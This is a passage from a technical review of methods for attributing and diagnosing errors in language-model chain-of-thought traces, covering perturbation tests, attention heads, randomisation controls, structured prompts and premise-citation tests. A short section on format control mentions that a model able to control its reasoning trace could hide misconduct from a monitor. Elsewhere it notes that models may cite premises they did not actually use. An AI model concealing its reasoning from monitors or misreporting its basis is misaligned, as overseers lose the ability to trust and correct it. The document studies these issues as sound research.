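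AttriCoT had a larger area than suppression in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where suppression's area was slightly larger. The gap between the two methods was smallest on ZebraLogic, where the distilled Llama model's areas were 277 for AttriCoT and 274 for suppression.

The test favors AttriCoT, however, because both delete units and measure the log probability of the text the model wrote. AttriCoT ranks first the unit whose deletion causes the largest drop, so no other ranking can beat it at the first point of the curve. For a target with ten earlier units, 20% is only two removals, so the method's definition determines much of the area. The later points are a fairer test because deleting several units together can have an effect that single deletions don't predict. Suppression may also do worse because it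 responds to changes in words the model could have written but didn't, which this test ignores.

For the attention-based entry, Wei and colleagues set the attention weights on a unit to zero in one layer, recalculated that layer's output and passed it almost directly to the model's output layer. This approximates deletion with little computation. It does not rank steps by the attention they receive, and it uses neither receiver heads nor reasoning-focus heads, so the result of 107 is not evidence against attention tracing. The comparison did not include a gradient method. The main table has no random ranking, so it is hard to say whether 107 is a weak result or close to chance.

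### Comparisons that include gradients

Walker and Ewetz tested gradient and masking methods side by side when they evaluated CAGE, which adds up influence along all paths through the written steps. The table shows RISE areas for deleting prompt sentences, with CAGE applied to each base method. Lower is better:

| Base method | MorehopQA, Llama 3 8B | MorehopQA, Qwen 3 8B | Word problems, Llama 3 8B | Word problems, Qwen 3 8B |
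|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.412 | 0.196 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.418 | 0.369 | 0.409 | 0.218 |
| Masking, change in distribution | 0.320 | 0.236 | 0.222 | 0.158 |
| Masking, drop in log probability | 0.307 | 0.230 | 0.221 | 0.154 |
| ReAGent | 0.319 | 0.233 | 0.218 | 0.149 |

The last three methods, which change the text and measure the result, beat both gradient methods in every column. The two masking methods replace sentences with the same end-of-text tokens that the test uses, which probably helps them. That can't be the whole explanation, because ReAGent substitutes plausible words instead and does equally well. The comparison did not include attention by itself.

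The methods rank differently on coverage, which measures whether an attribution spreads its credit over the sentences a person would need to solve the problem. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on word problems, integrated gradients had the best coverage of the five methods (0.635, against 0.420 to 0.483 for the three that change the text) but a worse RISE area than those three. The two measures can disagree without either being wrong, because the sentences a person needs may not be the ones whose removal affects the model.

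Yuan and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reasons about images. Their own method, VTRACE, adds up all paths as CAGE does. The table averages RISE over five of their six benchmarks, with image and text tokens ranked together:

| Method | Basis | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | Contributions along all paths | 0.177 | 0.623 |
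| FlashTrace | Contributions traced back through the response | 0.215 | 0.582 |
| AttnLRP | Relevance propagation | 0.237 | 0.552 |
| Information Flow Routes | Direct contributions | 0.242 | 0.542 |
| FlowTracer | Flow through a graph of attention weights | 0.245 | 0.535 |
| HETA | Gradients, including second-order ones | 0.265 | 0.520 |
| Attention rollout | Attention multiplied through the layers | 0.291 | 0.535 |
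| ReAGent | Replacing tokens | 0.327 | 0.375 |

ReAGent is now last by a wide margin. Walker and Ewetz used it to replace whole sentences in short prompts, but here it ranked hundreds of separate tokens and image patches. Each replacement then gives little information about any single token, which may explain the difference. A result for "perturbation methods" on a ten-sentence prompt doesn't carry over to token scores in a long context.

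Attention rollout did worse than relevance propagation and the methods that track what each token contributes, as expected, because it ignores the content of the vectors. But deletion and insertion tests don't always rank methods the same way. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, with only image tokens ranked, rollout was the best of the seven older methods at insertion (0.627) but fifth at deletion (0.444). A study that reported only one test could therefore make rollout look strong or weak, depending on the test.

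Yuan and colleagues also reported results separately for correct and incorrect answers, which few studies do. VTRACE's deletion area was 0.171 for correct answers and 0.176 for incorrect ones. With only image tokens, the areas were 0.333 and 0.398, respectively. The first comparison is encouraging for explaining failures, although it tests how the method ranks the input, not whether it can find a faulty step.

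### How well the methods agree

If two methods work differently but rank the same steps highly, each gives some support to the other. Bogdan and colleagues measured this on their twenty traces from the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using rank correlations:

| Comparison | Mean correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | .22 | .17 to .30 |
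| Suppression and resampling, all pairs | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 |

The first row compares the attention a sentence receives with its average effect on later sentences, not on the final answer. The other rows compare scores for pairs of sentences.

These correlations are reliably above zero (suppression and resampling correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces), but they are low. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of .20 means that two methods put about 57% of pairs of cases in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of .34 gives about 61%.

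Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that suppression aims at direct effects while resampling measures total effects, and that resampling is noisy. The higher correlation for nearby sentences supports the first reason, since there are fewer steps between them to carry an indirect effect. An analyst can check the second by splitting the 100 continuations for each sentence into two halves and correlating the two sets of scores. If the halves correlate at .5, about two thirds of the variation in scores based on all 100 continuations is real and the rest is noise. Even a perfect measure of the same effects would then correlate with those scores at only about .82, the square root of two thirds. Noise of this size alone could not explain a correlation as low as .20.

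This agreement is too weak to rely on when diagnosing a single failed trace. A line that receives high attention is only slightly more likely to have a large resampling effect, so the analyst still has to test it. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the two methods may be correctly measuring different effects.

### One trace under three methods

The trace about the base-16 number 66666 shows what each method contributes. In this trace, the model first gets 20 bits and later corrects this to 19.

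Resampling shows when the outcome changes. The chance of a correct answer falls between sentences 6 and 12, which narrows the search for the original mistake to those seven sentences. They include sentence 8, where the model first gets 20.

Receiver heads divide the rest of the trace into sections:

| Sentences | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 13–19 | Sets up the conversion to decimal |
| 20–33 | Calculates 419,430 |
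| 34–41 | Takes the base-2 logarithm, rounds it down and adds 1 to get 19 |
| 42–45 | Notices the conflict with 20 |
| 46–58 | Checks the decimal value |
| 59–62 | Checks the conversion to binary |

Splitting a long trace where a calculation starts or a conclusion appears makes it easier to read, but doesn't show which section caused the answer.

Suppression also reveals links between the sections. Three links make up the self-correction, and a second set connects the decimal value in sentence 32 to the decision to verify it in sentence 46 and to its confirmation in sentence 59. Receiver heads had also picked out sentences 46 and 59.

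The three results agree better than correlations of about .2 would suggest. Selection may partly explain this, since a trace of 66 sentences has 2,145 pairs and Bogdan and colleagues describe five strong links among them. They also used the attention patterns to write the account of the trace that the links then seem to confirm. The case illustrates well how to combine the methods, but the correlations across all twenty traces are better evidence of how often they agree.

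### Randomisation checks and the dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. When an analysis tests thousands of measurements without correcting for the number of comparisons, some will look significant by chance.

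*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. The paper demonstrates it with an untrained version of BERT, a language model, whose weights were random. Some of its internal activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict the sentiment better than chance. Likewise, an analyst who tests all 1,920 attention heads of a model at the 5% significance level should expect 96 to pass even if none of them does anything relevant.

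Correcting for multiple comparisons removes errors of this kind, but some patterns are large and reliable without reflecting anything the model learned. The paper cites work by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that saliency maps can still look plausible after the model's weights have been replaced with random ones. A randomisation check looks for this directly. The analyst runs the same method on the trained model and on versions with random weights, and compares the results. With *B* random versions,

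p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

Twenty versions are enough to reach 1/21, or about 0.048, so the check need not be expensive.

Suppose an attention head has learned nothing and spreads its weight evenly over all earlier tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, token 100 then receives an average weight of about 0.0026 from the tokens after it, while token 900 receives about 0.0011. The earlier token looks more than twice as important only because of its position. An analyst who finds that a sentence near the start of a trace receives a lot of attention therefore has to show that it receives more than an even spread would give it.

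A model with random weights can't write a sensible trace, but the paper also suggests resetting single layers, shuffling labels or using partly trained versions of the model. Some results on receiver heads already include such controls, comparing against randomly chosen heads and against a model that had not been trained on the traces.

The simplest control for a perturbation curve is to shuffle the scores among the steps 20 times and redraw the curve each time. If the real ranking's curve has a larger area than all 20 shuffled curves, the ranking does better than chance at the 5% level. Interpretations of the scores need controls too. Wei and colleagues found that the question's relative importance rises again from the middle of the output to about four fifths of the way through, and they interpret this as the model checking its answer against the question. They plan to test this further,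 and a first test could be whether the rise disappears in traces that contain no checking.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such checks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can all pass them. One reason is overdetermination, where more than one cause would have been enough, as when the tank trace states the 26 litres twice. An explanation that names only the first line then fits as well as one that names only the second. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or designing an intervention to separate them, such as deleting both lines. This recommendation does not apply to exploratory work, so an analyst may use unvalidated attention maps to choose which lines to test, as long as the evidence for the conclusion comes from the test.

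### Cost and access

The methods differ enough in the computation they need that some may be impractical. The following estimates are for a 144-sentence, 4,208-token trace from the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Resampling each of the 144 sentences 100 times takes 14,400 continuations. If each continuation is about as long as the rest of the original trace, they average 2,104 tokens and total about 30 million. Deleting each sentence once takes 144 forward passes over slightly less than the full trace, or about 0.6 million tokens. These passes are also much faster per token, because the model can process an existing text all at once instead of generating it token by token.

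Attention needs only one pass, but the full maps contain about 34 billion weights, which take up 68 GB at two bytes each. Averaging each layer's weights over sentences before moving to the next layer avoids most of this memory use, since one layer needs about 1.4 GB and the sentence maps for all heads contain only about 40 million numbers. Memory also limits some relevance methods. Yuan and colleagues report that AttnLRP used 87 GB at around 3,000 tokens and VTRACE used 31 GB.

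Resampling becomes practical when the analyst tests only suspicious sentences. Testing one sentence in the middle of the trace takes 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it, or about 0.4 million generated tokens. Fewer continuations require fewer tokens but give less precise estimates. For an answer that appears half the time, the standard error of its estimated share is 5 percentage points with 100 continuations and 11 percentage points with 20.

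The analyst's access to the model can rule out some methods. Attention, gradients and suppression require the model's weights. Resampling requires only text, but the analyst must be able to give the model a partial trace to continue. Deletion doesn't require the weights, but it does require log probabilities for text that the analyst supplies. Wei and colleagues call AttriCoT a black-box method, although they class log probabilities as white-box access in the caption to their overview of methods. Deletion works with a hosted model only if the service returns log probabilities for supplied text, not just for newly generated tokens.

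| Question | Access needed | Cost for this trace | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is each line true, and does it follow from earlier lines? | Text | One reading | Reading by a person or another model |
| Which earlier lines might this statement have drawn on? | Weights | One forward pass | Attention from selected heads |
| Which words or numbers is this statement sensitive to? | Weights and gradients | One backward pass for a simple score, dozens for integrated gradients | Gradient saliency or relevance propagation |
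| Which parts of the question influenced the answer through the trace? | Weights, or log probabilities if the base method is masking | Seconds to hours, depending on the base method | CAGE, FlashTrace or DeltaTrace |
| Which later steps depend directly on this one? | Log probabilities of supplied text | Two forward passes for one step, about 0.6 million tokens for all steps | Deletion, as in AttriCoT |
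| Does this step change the final answer? | Ability to continue a partial trace | About 0.4 million generated tokens for a step in the middle | Resampling |
| Which steps change the final answer most? | Ability to continue a partial trace | About 30 million generated tokens | Resampling every step |

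## Prompting for a trace that can be diagnosed

Every method described so far starts from a trace the model has already written. Someone who controls the prompt can also ask the model for a trace that is easier to search for errors.

If the model numbers its steps, the analyst doesn't have to guess where each one ends. Checking a step also requires knowing its inputs, as S3 of the tank trace shows. If each step names its premises, a person or a program can check it without reading the rest of the trace. When a step makes only one claim, tracing an error to that step identifies the faulty claim. Single claims also make methods such as CAGE less likely to attribute the answer to a source it did not use.

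Such a trace should therefore be easier to diagnose if the model still solves the problem, follows the format and actually uses the premises it names.

### A plain prompt and a structured one

A plain prompt for the tank problem might read:

> A tank holds 40 litres and drains at 3 litres a minute for 8 minutes. How much remains? Think step by step.

A structured prompt labels the facts and says what a step should look like:

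> Q1: A tank holds 40 litres.
> Q2: It drains at 3 litres a minute.
> Q3: It drains for 8 minutes.
>
> How many litres remain? Number your steps S1, S2 and so on, and make one claim in each. After the number, name the facts and earlier steps you use, or write "memory" if you use none. If you correct a step, write a new one and say which step it replaces. End with the answer and the step it comes from.

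A model that made the same mistake as before would then write something like this:

- S1 (memory): The drained volume is the rate times the time.
- S2 (S1, Q2, Q3): 3 × 8 = 26.
- S3 (Q1, S2): 40 − 26 = 14.
- Answer (S3): 14.

A short program can recompute S2 from Q2 and Q3 and flag it. The "memory" label marks S1 as knowledge from outside the question. The rule about corrections is needed because reasoning models often revise earlier work, and a numbered list alone would not show which steps still apply.

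The labels are only the model's own report of what it used. If S3 is labeled as using S2 but the model would have written S3 without S2, the label is wrong, and a reader can't tell this from the text.

### Thoughts written one at a time

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether dividing reasoning into separate steps helps a model find its own mistakes. A program asked the model for one step at a time, defined as one observation, calculation or deduction, and added each step to the text until an answer appeared. For comparison, the same model wrote an ordinary chain of thought in one piece. When an answer was wrong, the model had to give the number of the first faulty step or, for the ordinary chain, quote the faulty passage. The program then cut the text just before that point and had the model continue.

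The eight models had 3 to 120 billion parameters, and only the two GPT-OSS models are reasoning models. The problems came from six benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense. Three stronger models (Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini) each picked the first faulty step in a trace, and the earliest choice served as the reference. All three agreed on 51% of the traces, and their choices were within one step of each other on 74%.

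A localisation counted as clean if it fell on or before the reference step, so that the model continued from text with no known error. About 60% to 80% of localisations were clean with separate steps, compared with 30% to 45% with ordinary chains.

This is a lenient standard. If the first error is in step 6 of 10, a random guess is clean 60% of the time, and a model that always picks step 1 is clean every time. Samanta and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the model's choice and the reference. For the larger models, these distances cluster around zero, so these models were not simply picking early steps. The smaller models more often picked a step after the first error.

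The model also has to point to errors differently in the two conditions, by number in one and by quotation in the other, and a number is easier to give exactly. Numbering the sentences of the ordinary chains afterwards would show how much of the advantage comes from the numbers alone. The answer hardly matters to an analyst, because either explanation is a reason to prefer numbered steps.

Models were two to four times as likely to answer correctly when continuing from clean text as when continuing from text that still contained the first error. Easier problems may account for part of this difference, because their errors are probably easier to find and repair.

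These experiments used answers already known to be wrong. When the model had to judge whether its answer was wrong with a single check, the procedure made 10.9% of the correct answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones. An analyst should therefore establish that an answer is wrong before asking a model to find the error.

### Traces in the form of a program log

In *Watch Your Steps*, Cohen and Cohen (2024) prompted models to write a trace that looks like the log of a Python program and names the inputs of every step. The prompt describes each kind of step, with its inputs and outputs, and includes worked examples, but it contains no code, and no program is executed. For example, to decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the model writes a `sport_for` step, which takes a player or a phrase and returns a sport, and then a `consistent_sports` step, which compares two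 sports. With Anthropic's Sonnet 3, more than 99% of these steps were well formed, so software could split the traces reliably.

The format allowed Cohen and Cohen to sort errors by type. They examined 30 traces for each of 23 tasks, and 11.7% of the traces ended in a wrong answer. In 78% of those, some step returned a clearly wrong output. In the other 22%, no single step was clearly at fault, but the model combined the steps incorrectly, most often by copying a value from the wrong place. For example, `sport_for` correctly returned "soccer" for the player Santi Cazorla, but the model then passed "rugby" to the comparison.

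The same thing would happen in the tank problem if S2 gave 24 and S3 still subtracted 26. Checking each calculation would find nothing wrong, but the premise labels would reveal the error, because S3 lists S2 as a premise but uses a different number.

Errors of this kind were more common in tasks where the sequence of steps varies from question to question (*r* = .51), but their frequency was almost unrelated to the number of steps (*r* = .04). There were only about 18 such errors, and three tasks accounted for more than 80% of them, so these correlations are weak evidence about other tasks.

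Cohen and Cohen also tested whether a step depends only on the inputs it names. They call a step modular if

P(output | step, named inputs) = P(output | everything written so far)

To test this, they gave the model one step with only its named inputs, put the new output into the trace and had the model write the rest. They then checked whether accuracy, the number of steps or their order changed.

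One experiment removed the first sport from the inputs of `consistent_sports`, so the step named only one of the two sports it had to compare. Accuracy did not fall (98.4%, against 97.4% before), because the model could read the other sport elsewhere in the trace. When the step ran alone, its output matched the original only 56.8% of the time, but final accuracy was still 97.4% because the model often added a second comparison later. Checking only the final answer would have missed that the listed inputs were incomplete.

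In ordinary use, the test detected a change in only three of 25 steps from 12 language tasks, and in one of those three, interrupting the trace may have caused the change. Finding no change doesn't prove that a step is modular, but the result gives some reason to take named premises seriously, at least for Sonnet 3 on short problems.

### Symbols and attention patterns

*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses a more compact notation for logic problems. The prompt numbers the rules and includes two worked examples in which the model keeps a list of the facts it has derived. If Rule8 is that rough things are blue, a step is written `F(KB("Gary is rough"), Rule8) => "Gary is blue"`, where KB (knowledge base) is the list of facts. Each step names one rule and one earlier fact and makes one claim, so it meets all the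 requirements of the argument above.

Nguyen and colleagues looked at the last layer of Qwen3-8B as it processed one such trace and described heads of three types. In anchor heads, each token attends mainly to itself. In aggregation heads, many later tokens attend to a newly derived fact. Copy heads link a fact in the list to the place where the model first derived it, token by token, which produces a short diagonal line in the attention matrix. The researchers score this pattern for a whole head:

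diagonal score = (strong weights A(t, u) for which A(t + 1, u + 1) is also strong) / (all strong weights)

If a head has ten strong weights and four of them form one diagonal line, three of the ten have a strong neighbour, so the score is 0.3. Anchor heads also score highly, because a token's attention to itself lies on a diagonal.

Copy heads could help with an error like the one about rugby by showing where the model copied the word from, though Nguyen and colleagues did not use them this way. The paper also includes no map for an ordinary chain of thought, so we can't conclude from the example that the symbols created these patterns.

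They did test strengthening the attention, in selected heads, between a label such as "Rule14" and the text of the rule, which is often far away. With Qwen3-32B, accuracy on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, rose from 79.7% to 82.5%, a gain of 17 questions out of 600. Phi-4's accuracy did not change. In the larger models, strengthening the link in all heads also helped, so the gain doesn't confirm the roles the researchers assign to particular heads. It does suggest a risk in using labels alone, because the model has to retrieve the content behind them. Asking the model to copy the relevant value next to each label may reduce that risk.

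### Words in worked examples that mislead the model

Both formats depend on worked examples, which can introduce errors. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a problem on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct used an irrelevant statement from the worked example in the prompt, that each jar holds 160 quarters.

Yan and colleagues looked for such words by multiplying attention weights by gradients, as Step-Saliency does. They did this for every token the model wrote, because an example may affect the answer only through an intermediate step. The maps showed that "160" strongly influenced the output although it had gathered little information from the words around it. Yan and colleagues suggest that words like this mislead the model because they affect the output before the model has combined them with their context.

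They examined 180 wrong answers by hand:

| Type of error | Answers |
|---|---|
| Uses information from the worked example | 17 |
| Miscalculates | 41 |
| Reasons incorrectly | 57 |
| Repeats its output | 65 |

They attribute about 60% of the errors to distraction by the example. They had selected cases in which the example probably caused the failure, so this figure does not apply to wrong answers in general. Only the 17 answers in the first row visibly contain borrowed information. For the rest, the attribution depends on the maps.

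Yan and colleagues also tested blocking the suspicious words on a larger scale. Computing full gradients at every step would have been slow, so they used a simpler rule. If the 50th token of an example spread its attention evenly, it would give itself a weight of 1/50, or 0.02. A higher weight is taken as a sign that the token has gathered little from other tokens, and the method then stops the output from attending to it in that layer. This affected about 15% of the tokens in the GSM8K examples. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.9% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems (15 more correct answers out of 254), but only from 70.3% to 71.2% on GSM8K. The 70-billion-parameter model got one more answer right on AQuA and showed no gain on GSM8K, so misleading words seem to matter less for the larger model. None of the models in this study is a reasoning model.

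Using unusual numbers in a structured prompt's example makes this kind of error easy to spot. If the example is about 7,310 bricks and the trace for the tank problem contains 7,310, that number clearly came from the example.

### The cost in accuracy

A format that makes the model worse at the task would create errors as well as expose them. With Sonnet 3, program-like traces had little overall effect. Average accuracy over the 23 tasks was 86.4%, against 85.5% for ordinary chains of thought. The average conceals large differences, which were statistically significant for five tasks:

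| Task | Program-like trace (%) | Ordinary chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering adjectives | 97.9 | 85.8 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 87.9 | 73.7 |
| Closing brackets | 76.2 | 62.7 |
| Ordering objects from clues | 87.9 | 96.3 |
| Naming shapes from drawing commands | 40.0 | 53.3 |

The format lowered weaker models' scores more. On six of the tasks, four of the five open models lost between 9 and 13 percentage points, and one proprietary model fell from 92.6% to 68.0%.

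The symbolic notation went with higher accuracy for GPT-4, at 77.1% on ProofWriter against 67.4% for an ordinary chain of thought, although the second figure comes from an earlier paper by another group. How much structure the examples show also matters. Nguyen and colleagues tried a compact version that gives the reasoning only a minimal structure:

| Model | ProofWriter, full format (%) | ProofWriter, compact (%) | Logical Deduction, full format (%) | Logical Deduction, compact (%) |
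|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7 | 74.0 | 88.0 | 74.7 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 65.0 | 55.2 | 51.3 | 45.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 76.3 | 66.0 | 91.7 | 79.3 |

The compact format did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons when two further datasets were included. Stating the rule and the earlier fact in each step seems to help the model as well as the analyst on these problems.

So the objection about accuracy is serious for small models and unfamiliar notations, but much weaker for capable models when the format follows the task's natural steps. An analyst can settle it in a given case by running the plain and structured prompts on a few dozen problems with known answers. The comparison also shows whether both prompts produce the same wrong answers. If only the plain prompt fails, the structured trace has no error to find, and the analyst has to return to the plain prompt's trace.

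### Format instructions during reasoning

A reasoning model may also ignore the requested format while it is thinking. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 300 questions and six open reasoning models of 14 to 671 billion parameters. Each question came with one of six instructions: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a given sentence, use JSON, write only in capitals or avoid commas. On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time when it applied to the answer, but only 15.6% of the time when it applied to the trace. No model produced a trace in JSON, although GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its answers.

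Even 15.6% may overstate how much control the prompt had. Kwon and colleagues set the word limit at a length that 20% of each model's traces already met without the instruction, and English was one of the seven languages, so a model could satisfy some instructions by accident. On the other hand, none of the six instructions was for numbered steps, which models may produce more reliably than JSON because numbered steps are closer to how traces usually look.

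Closed models show the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning only 5% of the time, such as an instruction to avoid the word "chromosome" when reasoning about genetics. In a post about the study, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues report that further reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its trace. They welcome the weakness because a model that could control its trace could also hide misconduct from a monitor.

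Diagnosis and monitoring need different kinds of control, so this need not put them in conflict. Numbers and premise labels are additions, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that models with more control over additions and style mostly had traces that were easier to monitor. Control over leaving things out sometimes went with traces that were harder to monitor.

A prompt can instead ask for the structure in the answer, where models follow instructions more often than in the trace. But the answer is a new text that omits much of the trace. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the steps in both by type and found that steps evaluating earlier work made up 18.8% of the trace but 5.4% of the answer. The answer may therefore omit the passage where the model considered the right result and rejected it.

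An analyst who can edit the trace can instead end it as soon as it starts, as Zhang and colleagues did. The model then has to reason in its answer, in the requested format, with some loss of accuracy.

Training is another option. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on traces that follow instructions, which raised its compliance from 11% to 27%. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) trains models to write blocks of working, each followed by a short statement of its outcome. A larger model wrote the outcome statements in the training data by summarising each block of an existing trace, so an analyst should check that an outcome agrees with the working above it before using it as a premise. Where training isn't practical, the analyst can have another model add the premise links to the finished trace.

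### Worked examples for reasoning models

DeepSeek's researchers warned that worked examples might make reasoning models less accurate. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, tested this on six sets of mathematics problems with five distilled DeepSeek models and two others, all between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Adding either five worked examples or the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy in 72% of cases. The table compares the bare question with the five examples:

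| Distilled model | MATH, question only (%) | MATH, five examples (%) | AIME 2024, question only (%) | AIME 2024, five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 14.4 | 55.4 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 29.4 | 67.2 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Llama 8B | 64.3 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 35.3 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 42.3 | 79.0 | 10.0 | 43.3 |

The results for the bare question are suspiciously low. Xu and colleagues measured 72.6% for the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same examination, before applying StepFlow. Many of Ge and colleagues' traces without a prompt had fewer than 30 tokens, and on AIME 2024 the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 reflections (such as "Wait" or "let me check") per problem. Something in the setup apparently made the models stop too early or repeat themselves. The examples may mainly have corrected that, so the gains are poor evidence that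 examples help a model that already works properly. For the Llama model, which had the best score on the bare question, five examples reduced the number of correct answers on AIME 2024 from 11 out of 30 to 7, and the phrase alone reduced it to 1.

The effect on the traces matters at least as much for diagnosis. Adding examples reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's average number of reflections from 414 to fewer than 3, and many correct traces on MATH were only about 100 tokens long and roughly imitated the examples. A short trace is easier to read, but the model may have approached the problem differently than it did in the long trace that failed. Ge and colleagues also found that one example worked better than several. For a reasoning model, it therefore makes sense to start with a written description of the format and add a single example only if the model doesn't follow it.

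### Testing the evidence that a model cites

Even if the model follows the format and solves the problem, it may have reached the answer in some other way and written the premise labels to justify it. Neat structure can make this harder to notice.

One test gives the steps to a second solver that can't see the question. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write steps that describe each operation without giving intermediate results or the answer. A second copy of the model interpreted the steps, and ordinary software did the arithmetic. On average across four prompting methods, this setup reproduced 95.4% of the correct answers on MATH but only 38.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts that the steps did not contain.

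Only 1.7% of the wrong answers on MATH became right. Since software did the arithmetic, simple slips should have disappeared, so most of these errors were probably in the steps themselves. The test can therefore separate a bad plan from a bad calculation. If the solver got 16 from the steps for the tank, the plan was sound and the multiplication was wrong. But, like giving a trace to another model, the test doesn't show that the first model relied on the steps.

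To test dependence, the analyst has to change what the model can use. *Testing Explainability of Chain of Thought for Large Language Models* (2026) did this with 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, each of which comes with 20 numbered paragraphs and requires combining two to four facts. Three large open models reasoned step by step, listed the paragraphs they had used and answered. The researchers then removed either the uncited or the cited paragraphs and asked again:

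| Model | Same answer with only the cited paragraphs | Different answer without the first cited paragraph | Different answer without any cited paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.6% | 58.2% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 64.0% | 73.5% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 55.6% | 75.4% | 92.7% |

If the citations were complete, the first column would be close to 100%. The study concludes that the cited evidence is neither sufficient nor necessary for the answer. The last column supports a milder conclusion, because removing everything the model cited usually changed the answer. Removing the same number of random or uncited paragraphs had less effect, so the citations are informative about what the model used.

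The second prompt also allowed the model to answer "unknown", which counted as a changed answer, so a cautious model would look more dependent on its evidence. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a citation was false, because the model may know the missing fact from training or find it in another paragraph.

An analyst can adapt the procedure to a single failed answer:

1. Label every part of the prompt that supplies information, and ask for the answer together with the labels used.
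2. Repeat the unchanged prompt several times to see how often the answer varies by itself.
3. Remove the uncited parts and ask again, also several times.
4. Restore them, remove the cited parts and ask again.
5. Remove the same number of randomly chosen parts as a control.

Steps 3 and 4 have four possible outcomes:

| Without the uncited parts | Without the cited parts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
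| Same answer | Different answer | The cited parts were enough, and the answer depended on them |
| Same answer | Same answer | The cited parts were enough, but the model could also do without them |
| Different answer | Different answer | The model needed the cited parts and something it did not cite |
| Different answer | Same answer | The answer depended on something the model did not cite |

Suppose the tank prompt also contains Q4, a professor's opinion that 14 litres remain, and the model answers 14 while citing only Q1 to Q3. If it answers 16 when the analyst removes Q4, then Q4 affected the original answer even though the model didn't cite it. Removing Q3, which gives the draining time, would be less informative because the problem can't be solved without it. It is better to change the time, for example from 8 minutes to 9, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

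The same test works inside the trace. To check whether S3 depends on S2, the analyst keeps only Q1 and S2, has the model write S3 again, and repeats this with a corrected S2. If the model subtracts 26 in the first case and 24 in the second, the label on S3 is right, and the search for the error can move back to S2.

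## Finding the step that caused a wrong answer

Testing whether one step depends on another takes only a few runs, but repeating the test for every step of a long failed trace would take thousands. Cheaper checks can first narrow the search to a few suspects. A workable order is:

1. Run the question again, perhaps 20 times, and count how often the same wrong answer comes back.
2. Cut the failed trace into steps.
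3. For each step, list the earlier steps and the parts of the question that it relies on.
4. Check each step against those premises alone.
5. Separate the steps that introduced an error from those that inherited one.
6. Correct the earliest origin step, delete everything after it, let the model continue many times and count how often the answer changes.

The reruns show whether the model makes the error consistently, such as answering 14 to the tank question in 17 of 20 runs, or only occasionally. If it answers 14 only once, taking the most common of several answers would probably remove the error without any diagnosis. A recurring answer may also be correct and the answer key wrong. It helps to read a few of the other failed traces too, because the model may reach 14 in different ways.

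Items 2 to 5 give the following result for the tank:

| Step | Premises | Check against the premises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: The drained volume is the rate times the time | General knowledge | Passes | Correct |
| S2: 3 × 8 = 26 | S1 and the question | Fails | Origin step |
| S3: 40 − 26 = 14 | S2 and the question | Passes | Inherits the error |
| Answer: 14 | S3 | Passes | Inherits the error |

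A checker that saw the whole trace might reject S3 because 14 litres is wrong, or accept it because the subtraction is right. Checking S3 against its premises alone tests only the subtraction, so the step passes. Its link to S2 then shows where the false number came from.

### Premise-augmented chains

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) develops this kind of check. It defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. A language model can read everything up to a step and list all its premises at once, or it can judge each earlier step separately. For a trace of 144 sentences, the second method takes 10,296 judgements instead of 144. It was also less accurate, because the models marked indirectly relevant steps as premises. On correct GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o's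 precision was 89% with the first method and 75% with the second.

The method then has a model check each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against the premises. Mukherjee and colleagues call a fault in the step itself a native error. If a step is sound but one of its premises is wrong, the step contains an accumulation error, which a program can find by following the links. S2 contains a native error and S3 an accumulation error.

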